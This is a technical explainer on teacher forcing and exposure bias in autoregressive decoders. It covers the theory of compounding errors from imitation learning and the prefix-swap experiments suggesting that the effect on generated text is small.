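# Teacher forcing and exposure bias in autoregressive decoders, and the reliability of what they generate

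## How sequence decoders are trained and how they are used

An autoregressive decoder is a model that generates a sequence one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the earlier pieces and on any input. Most systems for translation, image captioning and conversation work this way. Developers usually train such a decoder by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each piece of a training text from the correct earlier pieces, even where it would have written something different. In use there is no correct text, so the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Exposure bias is the loss of quality that this switch may cause, and researchers have disagreed about its size since 2015. The dispute began with translation and captioning. It now also applies to newer decoders that describe another model's internal activity, where readers have few ways of catching a mistake.

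### Prediction and the teacher-forced loss

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens already in place form the prefix. Given the prefix and an input *x* (a sentence to translate, say, or a picture), the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Write $y_t$ for the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it. The probability of a whole sequence *y* of *T* tokens is then

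$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This factorization is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact for every distribution over sequences. The vocabulary includes a special end token, so the model can also predict where to stop.

To train the model, developers take a reference text and adjust the parameters θ so as to make that text more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss:

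$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every $y_{<t}$ in this sum is a reference prefix, meaning that it comes from the training data. Training on reference prefixes is called teacher forcing. Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation* that it follows directly from combining the chain rule with maximum-likelihood training, rather than being an added trick. If the only goal is to maximize likelihood, there is no reason to use any other prefix. A model that matched the true next-token distribution everywhere would, when sampled, produce prefixes with the same distribution as the reference ones, so problems arise only because real models are imperfect.

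Teacher forcing is older than neural text generation. Williams and Zipser (1989) named it in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, which studied networks that carry an internal state from one time step to the next. The passage that names it, reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, describes a technique already in frequent use. Wherever a correct value exists for a unit's output, that value replaces the actual output in the computation that follows. Pearlmutter (1990), in *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, added that the error is measured before the forcing, which still holds. According to Pearlmutter, Williams and Zipser had radically cut their training time, although others with more hidden units had run into difficulties.

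Teacher forcing is appealing partly because it allows parallel training. Pearlmutter noticed an early form of this in a design by Michael Jordan, where the only feedback runs from the network's outputs back to its inputs. Replacing those outputs with reference values removes the feedback path, so each time step becomes a separate training problem. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, benefit in the same way. Every reference prefix exists before training starts, so one pass over a text yields predictions for all its positions. If the prefix contains the model's own tokens, the prediction at position *t* can't be computed until the token at position *t* − 1 has been generated, which is why *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) calls the original method for training on such prefixes inherently sequential.

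Teacher forcing also needs no sampling, which keeps the gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters) steady. Picking a token is a discrete choice that gradients can't pass through, so methods that learn from sampled text have to estimate the gradient from random draws. These estimates are noisy, especially early in training, when the samples are close to gibberish. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and the typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. That makes at least $10^{40}$ possible sentences, and a randomly initialised model has almost no chance of sampling a good one. Their method, which learns from samples, therefore starts from a model already trained with teacher forcing.

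### One model, two prefixes

In this example, a decoder translates the German sentence *Der Zug fährt um neun ab* into English. The reference translation is "The train leaves at nine", and the probabilities below are invented. The left columns show the probability that the model assigns to each reference token during training. The right columns show free-running generation, in which the model's previous outputs form the prefix. The system here uses greedy decoding, which means it always takes the most probable token.

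| Position | Reference prefix | Reference token | Own prefix | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | The, 0.95 | (start) | The, 0.95 |
| 2 | The | train, 0.90 | The | train, 0.90 |
| 3 | The train | leaves, 0.40 | The train | goes, 0.45 |
| 4 | The train leaves | at, 0.90 | The train goes | to, 0.60 |
| 5 | The train leaves at | nine, 0.95 | The train goes to | Berlin, 0.50 |

On the reference prefixes the model does well. Four of the five reference tokens are its top choice, and the fifth loses narrowly. The total loss is 1.23, or about 0.25 per token. The usual way to report this is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which comes to 1.28. (A perplexity of 1 would be perfect prediction.)

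When the same model, with the same parameters, is fed its own output, it produces "The train goes to Berlin". The sentence is fluent English, but it omits the departure time and adds a city that is not in the German.

The error at position 3 was minor. A competent translator given "The train goes" would continue with "at nine" and lose very little. But suppose that in the training data, translations of timetable sentences always used "leaves", while "goes" was nearly always followed by "to" and a place. Then this German sentence and the prefix "The train goes" never appeared together in training, and the model's prediction follows general English usage more than the German input. It assigns "at" a probability of only 0.30. After the next token, the translation can no longer recover the departure time.

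Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues described this mechanism for text decoders in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They argued that an early mistake becomes part of the input and may put the model in a region of its state space that it never visited in training, where further mistakes are likely. They credited earlier work on control and reinforcement learning with noticing the same discrepancy, and proposed mixing the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues introduced the name "exposure bias" a few months later. *Professor Forcing* (2016) treated "teacher forcing" and "free-running" as two modes of one network and tried to make the network's behaviour in the two indistinguishable.

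### What counts as exposure bias

Ranzato and colleagues used the term "exposure bias" for the discrepancy itself, in which a model is trained only on the training distribution and not on its own predictions. Many later papers do the same. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), for instance, defines exposure bias as the mismatch and writes it as an inequality between the model's next-token distribution given its own prefix and its distribution given the reference prefix. But this inequality doesn't measure harm, because it holds for almost any useful decoder. Even a flawless translator *should* predict something different after "The train goes" than after "The train leaves".

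Schmidt complained that people use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, when teacher forcing is the cause (if there is one) and exposure bias the symptom. It is more useful to keep them apart and define exposure bias as the loss of quality that arises because a model trained on reference prefixes must continue from its own. Nearly every decoder is trained on one kind of prefix and used on the other, but whether this reduces quality is an empirical question, and the loss can be very small.

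Training a model on correct earlier choices can do little harm, even though it must rely on its own choices in use. *S2LMR* (2026) presents a retrieval model that picks passages out of a long document in several steps, each depending on the passages already chosen. The paper compares training on correct earlier choices with training that also used the model's own, noisier ones. On documents of the length used in training, the two versions came within 0.04 of each other on an exact-match score. On longer documents, the version trained on noisy choices deteriorated noticeably faster.

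In audio, by contrast, *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) describes a decoder that cleans up noisy speech, and reports a considerable drop on every quality measure when the decoder runs on its own tokens instead of reference ones. This decoder often emits several tokens per time step, which makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. But the whole drop can't be attributed to exposure bias, because the reference prefix consists of the clean speech that the decoder is supposed to recover, and so reveals part of the answer. Any decoder would score better with that help, however it was trained.

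### Errors with other causes

The model's ranking of "goes" above "leaves" in the example is an ordinary per-step error, not exposure bias, because it occurred on a reference prefix, "The train". Every imperfect model makes such errors, and more data or a larger network would reduce them. Exposure bias can enter only at position 4, where the prefix no longer matches the reference.

To separate the two in a real model, one needs to know what a good continuation of a *flawed* prefix would be. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, posit an oracle that supplies the correct next-token distribution for any prefix, good or bad, and define the error at each step as the divergence of the model's distribution from the oracle's. Let ε be the average error per token on reference prefixes, and let *R* be the total error over *l* tokens when the model runs on its own prefixes.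 If those prefixes did no damage, *R* would equal *l*ε. The excess accumulated error is whatever lies above that, as a percentage:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{R - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon} \times 100$$

An error of 0.1 per token on reference prefixes should add up to 0.5 over five tokens. If the measured total on the model's own prefixes is 0.8, the excess is 60%. Perplexity does not measure this excess because it is computed only on reference prefixes. The decoder in the example would have a perplexity of 1.28 whether it continued "The train goes" with "at nine" or "to Berlin".

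Oracles are rarely available for human language, but when researchers train a small model to imitate a large one, the large model can serve as a substitute because it can score any prefix. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) subtracts the accumulated divergence on reference prefixes from that on the small model's own prefixes. *DistillLens* (2026) expresses the excess as a percentage and attributes it solely to drift arising from the small model's own prefixes. That seems right about where the errors occur, but it doesn't establish why they occur. A muddled prefix may be harder for any model of that size to continue, so attributing the errors to teacher forcing would require showing that a comparable model trained differently handles such prefixes better.

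The term "exposure bias" is often also applied to a mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation, which Ranzato and colleagues listed as a separate drawback of standard training. The loss scores one word at a time, while translation researchers judge output by scores such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. At position 3 of the example, the loss depends only on the 0.40 for "leaves". It would be the same whether the remaining 0.60 went to "departs", which is also a good word, or to "banana". This mismatch does not depend on where the prefixes come from. Two of the four training methods that Ranzato and colleagues compared use the model's own predictions as prefixes and still score word by word. Their preferred method changes both the prefixes and the objective, so an improvement from it is not by itself evidence about exposure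 bias.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which need not produce the most probable sequence. Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives 0.29 for the reference translation, "The train leaves at nine", and only 0.12 for "The train goes to Berlin", the sequence that greedy decoding chose. Beam search, which keeps several partial sequences and drops the least probable, would have found the reference translation with a beam of two. Bengio and colleagues mention beam search as a partial remedy for the mismatch, and Ranzato and colleagues put its usual benefit at one or two BLEU points. But although beam search can avoid the prefix "The train goes", it doesn't make the model any better at continuing it. A system that samples tokens according to their probabilities, as many do, will choose "goes" after "The train" 45% of the time and has no other partial sequence to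 fall back on.

### When nobody can check the source

A reader who knows a little German can catch "Berlin" by checking the source sentence, but other inputs are harder to check. An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network holds at a given layer and token position while it processes a text. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and generates text about it autoregressively, one token at a time. If the activation comes from the middle of a lease but the first noun in the description is "recipe", the verbalizer continues from that word and may go on to mention ingredients and an oven, with each detail fitting the one before. The coherence that makes most texts more trustworthy could here come entirely from the prefix, with no basis in the activation, and someone who cannot read the vector has no source text to check the description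 against.

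## What theory says about errors that build up

In the Berlin translation, one slightly odd verb led to two wrong tokens. A longer text has more places where such a slip can happen and more tokens that it can affect, so the number of wrong tokens could in principle grow much faster than the length. How fast it grows depends on whether the decoder can recover from a slip and how well it fits its training data. Most of the mathematics comes from imitation learning, which studies how machines learn a task, such as driving, from records of an expert doing it.

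### Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning

An imitation learner passes through a series of states, such as the successive views from a car. In each state it takes an action, which helps determine the next state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which uses only the expert's records and fits the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A careful driver's records contain few views from the edge of the road, so a cloned policy has few examples of how to act once it has drifted there.

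Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is the same procedure. The state is the prefix (with any input), the action is the next token, and the next state is the old prefix with that token appended. The expert is whatever process wrote the training texts. Let $d_o^t$ be the distribution of prefixes that the expert produces by step *t*, and $\ell(s)$ the model's loss in state *s*. Behaviour cloning minimizes

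$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_o^t}[\ell(s)]$$

If $\ell(s)$ is the expected −log *p* of the expert's next token, this is the teacher-forced loss, averaged over training texts. Subtracting the expert's own loss gives the per-step error from the previous section, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the expert. The expert's loss doesn't depend on the model, so subtracting it doesn't change the best parameters.

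In use, the prefixes come from $d_p^t$, the distribution that the model itself produces:

$$L_{\text{use}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_p^t}[\ell(s)]$$

Only the subscript has changed, and the theory is about how far apart the two sums can be.

### Why one mistake can cost *T* steps

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step is either right (cost 0) or wrong (cost 1). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner errs at step *t* in a state the expert would have reached, and let ε be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over *T* steps.

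Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would have been. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the learner is lost from then on, and all *T* − *t* + 1 remaining steps are wrong, counting step *t*. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong steps}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

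*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives an error bound that is quadratic in the number of steps, *T*. One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can make go wrong.

Now let the error rate be 0.01 at every step and let *T* be 100. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, step *t* is wrong with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of these probabilities, about 37. If each mistake affects only its own step, the expected number is 100 × 0.01, or 1. The table shows how the two cases diverge at the same error rate.

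| Steps | Each mistake lasts one step | First mistake spoils the rest | Bound, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

With an average error rate of 0.01, the bound allows every step to be wrong at 100 steps, so it tells us nothing for sequences of that length or longer. But a learner can make as many errors as the bound allows at 100 steps. If it always errs at step 1 and never errs in any later state the expert visits, its average error rate, which doesn't show where the errors fall, is 0.01, and all 100 steps can go wrong.

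The growth can be quadratic even when mistakes are not permanent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence prediction example that Kääriäinen constructed in 2006 and gives the formula for its expected number of mistakes. The formula fits a string of bits where each bit depends on the one before, so a slip flips every later bit until another slip flips them back. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, it gives about 29 mistakes.

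Arora and colleagues apply the bounds to text, placing the total error of a teacher-forced model on its own prefixes between *T*ε and *T*²ε. The upper bound requires a per-step loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and KL divergence doesn't guarantee this. If the expert chooses between two words with equal probability and the model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005, although each probability is off by 5 percentage points. KL divergence also has no maximum, while the driving proof requires costs between 0 and 1. The lower bound assumes that the model's own prefixes are no easier to continue than reference ones, which is plausible but not guaranteed. It is better to treat the two bounds as reference lines for measurements, such as those of excess accumulated error in the experiments described later.

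### Learning in one's own states

A different way of counting gives a linear bound. Let the learner act for the first *k* steps and the expert for the rest. At *k* = 0 the expert does everything, and at *k* = *T* the learner does. Raising *k* by one changes a single decision, which the learner makes in a state that it reached by itself. If it agrees with the expert there, the total cost doesn't change. If it disagrees, the cost rises by at most *u*, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the *T* changes gives

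$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

where *J* is total expected cost and ε′ is the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert *in its own states*.

How the bound grows with *T* now depends on *u*. If the loss counts only disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as a competent translator can after "The train goes", *u* is a small constant. If a single action can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

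In the 100-step example where the first mistake spoils the rest, the error rate ε is 0.01 but ε′ is 0.37. Behaviour cloning directly reduces only ε. To reduce ε′, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first clones a policy from the expert's records. It then runs that policy, has the expert label every state reached with the correct action, and trains the next policy on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the data include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. In their test on Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so its records didn't show what to do right next to one.

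DAgger's guarantee requires that the loss be bounded and strongly convex, that the expert's share of control shrink quickly over the rounds, and that the number of rounds grow roughly as $uT$. With unlimited samples in each round, at least one of the resulting policies then has a total cost at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ above the expert's, plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on all the states collected. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, and $\varepsilon_N$ may be large if no available policy can handle all those states. A more practical difficulty with text is that DAgger needs an expert who will continue any prefix, and a training text doesn't show how its author would continue a prefix that departs from it, such as "The train goes". Most of the methods that developers have tried on text, which a later section covers, use substitutes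 for this expert.

### What an exact model would do

The bounds so far take the learner's mistakes as given, but Schmidt argues that these mistakes are the whole problem. If a model matched the true next-token distribution for every prefix, its prefixes would be distributed like the reference ones, because each token would have the right distribution given the tokens before it. $L_{\text{train}}$ would then equal $L_{\text{use}}$. With enough capacity and data, teacher forcing could produce such a model. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by a measure of quality other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated.

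The argument applies to sampling, not to greedy decoding, which produces prefixes that don't follow the distribution of real text even when the model is exact. A decoder that exactly matched a set of flawed descriptions of activations would also reproduce their flaws.

A close fit also gives some protection. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the distributions of whole texts is the sum of the per-token divergences on reference prefixes, which is *T*ε if ε now stands for the average divergence. Pinsker's inequality then implies that, for any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's samples and real texts differ on average by at most

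$$\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$$

For 100 tokens and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.07. So a low enough loss on reference prefixes guarantees good free-running text, even though the model never trains on prefixes it generated. But at ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.71, which guarantees almost nothing.

Rare prefixes explain why the guarantee weakens so quickly. A model might give 1% of its probability at each step to tokens that no author would write. This adds only about 0.01 per token to the teacher-forced loss, which is hardly noticeable, yet 63% of the model's 100-token samples will contain at least one such token. The resulting prefix never occurs in the training distribution, so the model's predictions after it don't affect the loss. Predictions after a prefix that is merely rare barely affect it, because the loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs.

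Finite data make this worse, since most long prefixes occur in a corpus once or not at all. The model has to predict from what it learned on similar prefixes, so Schmidt's word "generalisation" is apt here. But if capacity is limited, the choice of loss matters too. Teacher forcing will sacrifice accuracy on prefixes that people seldom write to improve it on those they write often, even if the model will often produce the rare ones itself. Schmidt's argument shows that teacher forcing doesn't make exposure bias inevitable, but not that it is the best way to train a model that can't fit exactly.

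Schmidt expects the problem to matter less in translation, because the source sentence stays available at every step. The source can help the decoder recover from an error, but only if the decoder still uses it after an unfamiliar prefix, which it mostly didn't in the Berlin example.

### When longer sequences cost nothing extra

With finite data, the growth of errors can still be much milder than *T*². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in teacher forcing, can avoid any dependence on length. The simplest version of their theorem assumes a deterministic expert and a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's. The total reward for a whole sequence must lie between 0 and *R*. If the learner trains on *n* sequences, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

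$$\text{shortfall in reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

*T* doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, but it can still affect it through *R*, if the maximum reward is higher for longer sequences, or through |Π|, if longer sequences need a richer class. With a fixed reward for a correct final answer, *R* stays constant. With one point for every correct token, *R* equals *T* and the bound grows linearly in *T*. The authors expect log |Π| to stay roughly constant when all steps share the same parameters, as in a transformer. If each step has separate parameters, log |Π| grows with *T*, and combining this with a reward at every step makes the bound quadratic again.

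This result is compatible with the older bound because the older bound holds the per-step error ε fixed as *T* grows, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of training sequences fixed. Their proof uses the chance that learner and expert disagree *anywhere* in a sequence. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them generates the sequence. The chance measured on reference prefixes therefore applies to the learner's own prefixes without an extra factor of *T*, and the shortfall is at most *R* times that chance. For the chance to stay level as sequences get longer, mistakes must become rarer per step or be concentrated in the same few sequences. A lower error rate per step is plausible because longer sequences contain more examples to learn from.

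Human text is not deterministic, since an author could have continued most sentences in several ways, and the theorem is weaker for random experts. With a fixed *R*, the bound still doesn't depend on length, but the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general, so halving it takes four times the data. If every step earns a reward, the learner may need on the order of *T*² sequences to do well. Consulting the expert during training can't remove that requirement in general, although the number of sequences needed grows only linearly with *T* if no single action can change the expected later reward by much.

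Training on the learner's own states can still help in some problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, and the learner can correct a bad first action in the second step. A cloning method needs a great many examples to learn the rule, but DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from only a few episodes. The example is contrived, but the same could happen in writing, where it may be easier to continue sensibly from an awkward opening than to learn exactly how good authors open.

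Their experiments partly support the theory. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall barely grew on a simulated walking task and fell slightly on an Atari game. It did rise with length when they trained a small transformer to complete strings of nested brackets by imitating another transformer of the same architecture. They attribute this rise to longer bracket strings needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of complexity based on the expert's weights rose too. That is consistent with the theorem, but longer text may well be harder in the same way, so the theorem guarantees little about text generation.

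In their position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) still take the worst-case view. They argue that teacher-forced models never learn to recover from failure, because training resets the prefix to the truth after every prediction. They cite Foster, Block and Misra to support the claim that the error bound grows faster than linearly. Some of the bounds in that work do grow that fast, but its main result is a set of conditions under which the growth disappears. The claim that models never learn to recover is also too strong, because real texts contain detours and corrections, and a model may handle a new prefix well by generalizing from similar ones it has seen.

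### When no available model fits

The theorem for deterministic experts assumed that some policy in the class matches the expert exactly. That assumption almost certainly fails for a small model trained on the whole internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure a model's error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole texts, which is zero for a perfect match and limits the loss on any quality score between 0 and 1. They construct cases in which the best model in the class has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training, however much data it uses, selects one whose error is of order $T\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant ceiling.

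An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has exactly one correct text of 500 tokens, and training selects one of two models. Model A is perfect on 99% of inputs, but on the other 1% it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.5. Model B gives the correct first token a probability of 0.05 on every input and is perfect after that. Model A is clearly better, since it produces the right text for 99% of inputs, while Model B gets the first token wrong 95% of the time. But the average log loss per text is 0.01 × 500 × log 2 = 3.47 for Model A and −log 0.05 = 3.00 for Model B, so next-token training selects Model B. With texts of 50 tokens, Model A's loss would be 0.35 and training would select it instead. On the inputs where Model A does badly, its loss keeps growing with each token, even after the text is almost certain to be wrong, and on long texts this loss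 outweighs its success on the other inputs.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If the true probability of a token is never more than *W* times the probability the model gives it, next-token training does worse than the best model in the class by at most a factor of order *T* log *W* / δ, plus terms that vanish as data accumulate. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure. Without a cap such as *W*, the factor can be infinite.

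Changing the token-level loss won't remove the factor of *T* in the worst case. The proof covers any method that fits the steps one after another, even one that takes its own earlier choices into account, as some training on the learner's own states does. But it needs a model class with separate parameters for each step, whereas a transformer shares its parameters across steps. It also relies on a case where the best model's error is only $2^{-T}$. At 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, and an error a hundred times larger would still be harmless. The result limits what anyone can guarantee, but it is little evidence of how badly an actual language model will do.

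The training texts contain enough information to avoid the extra error. A method called the ρ-estimator compares candidate models by their probabilities for whole sequences and caps each sequence's influence on the comparison. Rohatgi and colleagues show that its error stays within a constant factor of the best model's, whatever the length. The method uses only reference texts, so in this setting the extra error comes from how the objective adds up token losses, and a remedy need not involve prefixes generated by the model. But the ρ-estimator is impractical for large models because it has to search over pairs of candidate models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor even for a simplified class of linear models.

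### Does correctness decay exponentially?

A popular argument uses much less mathematics and has a bleaker conclusion. If each token is wrong with probability ε, and a text is correct only if every token is, a text of *T* tokens is correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.37 at 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues name the computer scientist Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limitation.

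The calculation assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every position and impossible to repair. Dropping independence can change the result greatly. Suppose that 10% of texts are hard, with an error rate of 0.1 per token, and the rest contain no errors. The average rate is still 0.01, but about 90% of 100-token texts are entirely correct. A product formula holds exactly if $\varepsilon_t$ means the chance of an error at step *t* *given that everything before it was right*. Exponential decay requires that chance to stay above some fixed level, but in this example it soon falls towards zero, because nearly all the texts that are still correct are easy ones.

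When some tokens are riskier than others, the chance of a correct text depends on the number of risky decisions, which may grow much more slowly than the number of tokens. Suppose 5 tokens in a text of 100 involve a real decision, each with a 20% risk of error, and the rest are safe. The chance of a correct text is then 0.33, slightly lower than if the same total risk were spread evenly over all 100 tokens. But if the text grows to 1,000 tokens without any new decisions, the chance is still 0.33.

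Allowing the decoder to recover from mistakes changes the result most. If it makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step, and gets back on course with probability 0.2 at each step after that, the share of time it spends off course levels off at about 5% as the text gets longer. A model that corrects a wrong intermediate result may still reach the right answer, although the formula would count the whole text as a failure from the first wrong token.

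The definition of an error also matters. If the standard is an exact match with one reference, even a perfect model fails more often as texts get longer, because it will sometimes write "departs" where the reference has "leaves". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the standard explicit by calling an output acceptable when its distance from the reference is within a tolerance. If that distance is based on meaning, a paraphrase adds nothing to it, and an error counts only when it makes the content wrong.

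Majumdar then derives a version of exponential decay. Suppose that, as long as the output is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself, even after a correct prefix. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) \le \gamma(T)\,e^{-\varepsilon T}$$

where γ(*T*) is at most 1 and accounts for the extra failures that earlier deviations cause. The proof assumes that deviations add up and that later tokens never bring the output closer to the reference. So the result doesn't show that errors are irreparable, because that is one of its premises. A decoder that can correct itself, or a task where most steps carry no risk, falls outside it.

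Majumdar also considers a verifier that checks the prefix during generation and replaces it with a deviation-free one when it finds a deviation. The proposition applies only if this replacement never increases the deviation at any later step. Under that condition, the extra risk from earlier deviations is no higher at any step than without the verifier, and γ(*T*) is at least as large. This can raise the upper limit on the probability of an acceptable text, but it does not prove that the probability itself rises. The factor $e^{-\varepsilon T}$ remains because the verifier does not prevent errors that the model makes after a correct prefix.

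Whether such a verifier can exist depends on the task. Majumdar points out that many errors in code break local rules of syntax or type, so a verifier can find them soon after they appear. A partial poem is harder to judge because its quality depends on lines that the model hasn't written yet. Real verifiers also make mistakes, and one that sometimes replaces a sound prefix with a worse one doesn't meet the proposition's condition.

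## Experiments that swap the model's own prefix for a real one

The theory is compatible with almost any outcome, from no extra error to a text that never recovers from its first error. To test this, researchers can give a trained decoder a prefix that a person wrote and one that the decoder generated itself, then compare the continuations. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations of human text should be clearly better, and their advantage should grow with the length of the prefix.

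### What the swap can and cannot isolate

Both continuations use the same parameters, decoding method and opening prompt. Mistakes the decoder makes regardless of prefix will appear in both, so a systematic difference between them must come from the prefix.

The advantage of a real prefix does not necessarily come from the training method. A biographer's paragraph about an air force officer supplies real postings and dates. A generated paragraph may be vague, and its continuation can suffer because there is less to build on. In translation the advantage is larger still, because the reference prefix is part of the answer. The comparison can also hide a real weakness, because generated text can be blander than human text and so easier to continue.

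Blaming teacher forcing for a gap also requires a control, namely a comparable decoder trained in some other way.

Scoring is also difficult because changing the prefix changes what a good continuation would be, so no single reference answer fits both. Researchers can score the continuations without considering the prefix, or use an oracle to determine what should come next after each prefix. Continuations longer than one token also make the difference between the two conditions less clear, because from the second token on the decoder relies partly on its own output in both.

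### A gap of a few percent

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), He, Zhang and colleagues concluded from such swaps that the damage from exposure bias is limited and doesn't seem to build up during generation. Their 2019 preprint, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, describes the experiments in detail.

They trained their main model, a 16-layer transformer, on half of WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and kept the other half for comparison. Each trial began with 20 tokens from a real article. A prefix of 20 to 60 tokens followed, either the article's own or one the model had generated, and the model then wrote 20 more. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, but in their main tests He and colleagues sampled from the model's full distribution, because restricted sampling makes generated prefixes cleaner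 and could hide exposure bias.

They measured quality by comparing 10,000 continuations with 10,000 real passages, using BLEU and two related scores, NIST and METEOR. They measured diversity with the entropy of short word sequences and with backward BLEU, which measures how well the generated text covers the phrasing of real text. They then divided the score for continuations of real prefixes by the score for continuations of the model's own prefixes, so a ratio above 1 means real prefixes helped.

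None of these scores checks whether a continuation fits its prefix. He and colleagues therefore added a measure of consistency, which compares the model's next-token distribution $p_M$ with the true one, $p_D$:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average } D(p_M, p_D) \text{ after the model's own prefixes}}{\text{average } D(p_M, p_D) \text{ after real prefixes}}$$

Here *D* is a distance between distributions. He and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL divergence. Nobody knows $p_D$ for human text, so they used a large transformer as the source of the data instead. They trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from this transformer, and could then compute the "true" distribution after any prefix, however odd.

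| Measure | 20-token prefix | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| METEOR | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| Backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Human rating, quality | 1.005 | 1.012 | 1.007 |
| Human rating, consistency | 1.038 | 1.031 | 1.033 |
| BLEU, shuffled real prefix | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Jensen–Shannon, shuffled real prefix | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

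Nearly all the ratios for the model's own prefixes are slightly above 1. Only the backward BLEU ratio drifts upward with length, reaching at most 1.008. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results, as did an older recurrent network.

The last two rows show how sensitive the measures are. He et al. scrambled the word order of real prefixes, and even then BLEU was only 6 to 10% higher with the intact ones. A score that changes so little when the prefix is scrambled could easily miss a subtler problem. The divergence rose by almost 90% with scrambled prefixes, so its increase of 1 to 3% on the model's own prefixes is better evidence that the effect is small.

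Crowd workers scored 250 continuations per condition from 0 to 5, with five workers rating each one. They judged quality before seeing the context, so that a clumsy prefix wouldn't affect their scores. Quality averaged 3.61 after real 60-token prefixes and 3.59 after generated ones. The difference between conditions varied by about 0.08 from batch to batch, so the study couldn't reliably detect a gap of 0.02. The gap in consistency was larger, at 0.11 to 0.13 points. Some of it probably comes from the prefixes rather than the continuations, because a continuation can hardly seem consistent with a prefix that makes little sense.

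### Recovering from bad text

He et al. suggest that the gap stays small because the model can recover. They gave the model a scrambled prefix and let it write for a while before scoring its output. The penalty from the scrambling shrank markedly as this interval grew, whereas it should have increased if errors compounded.

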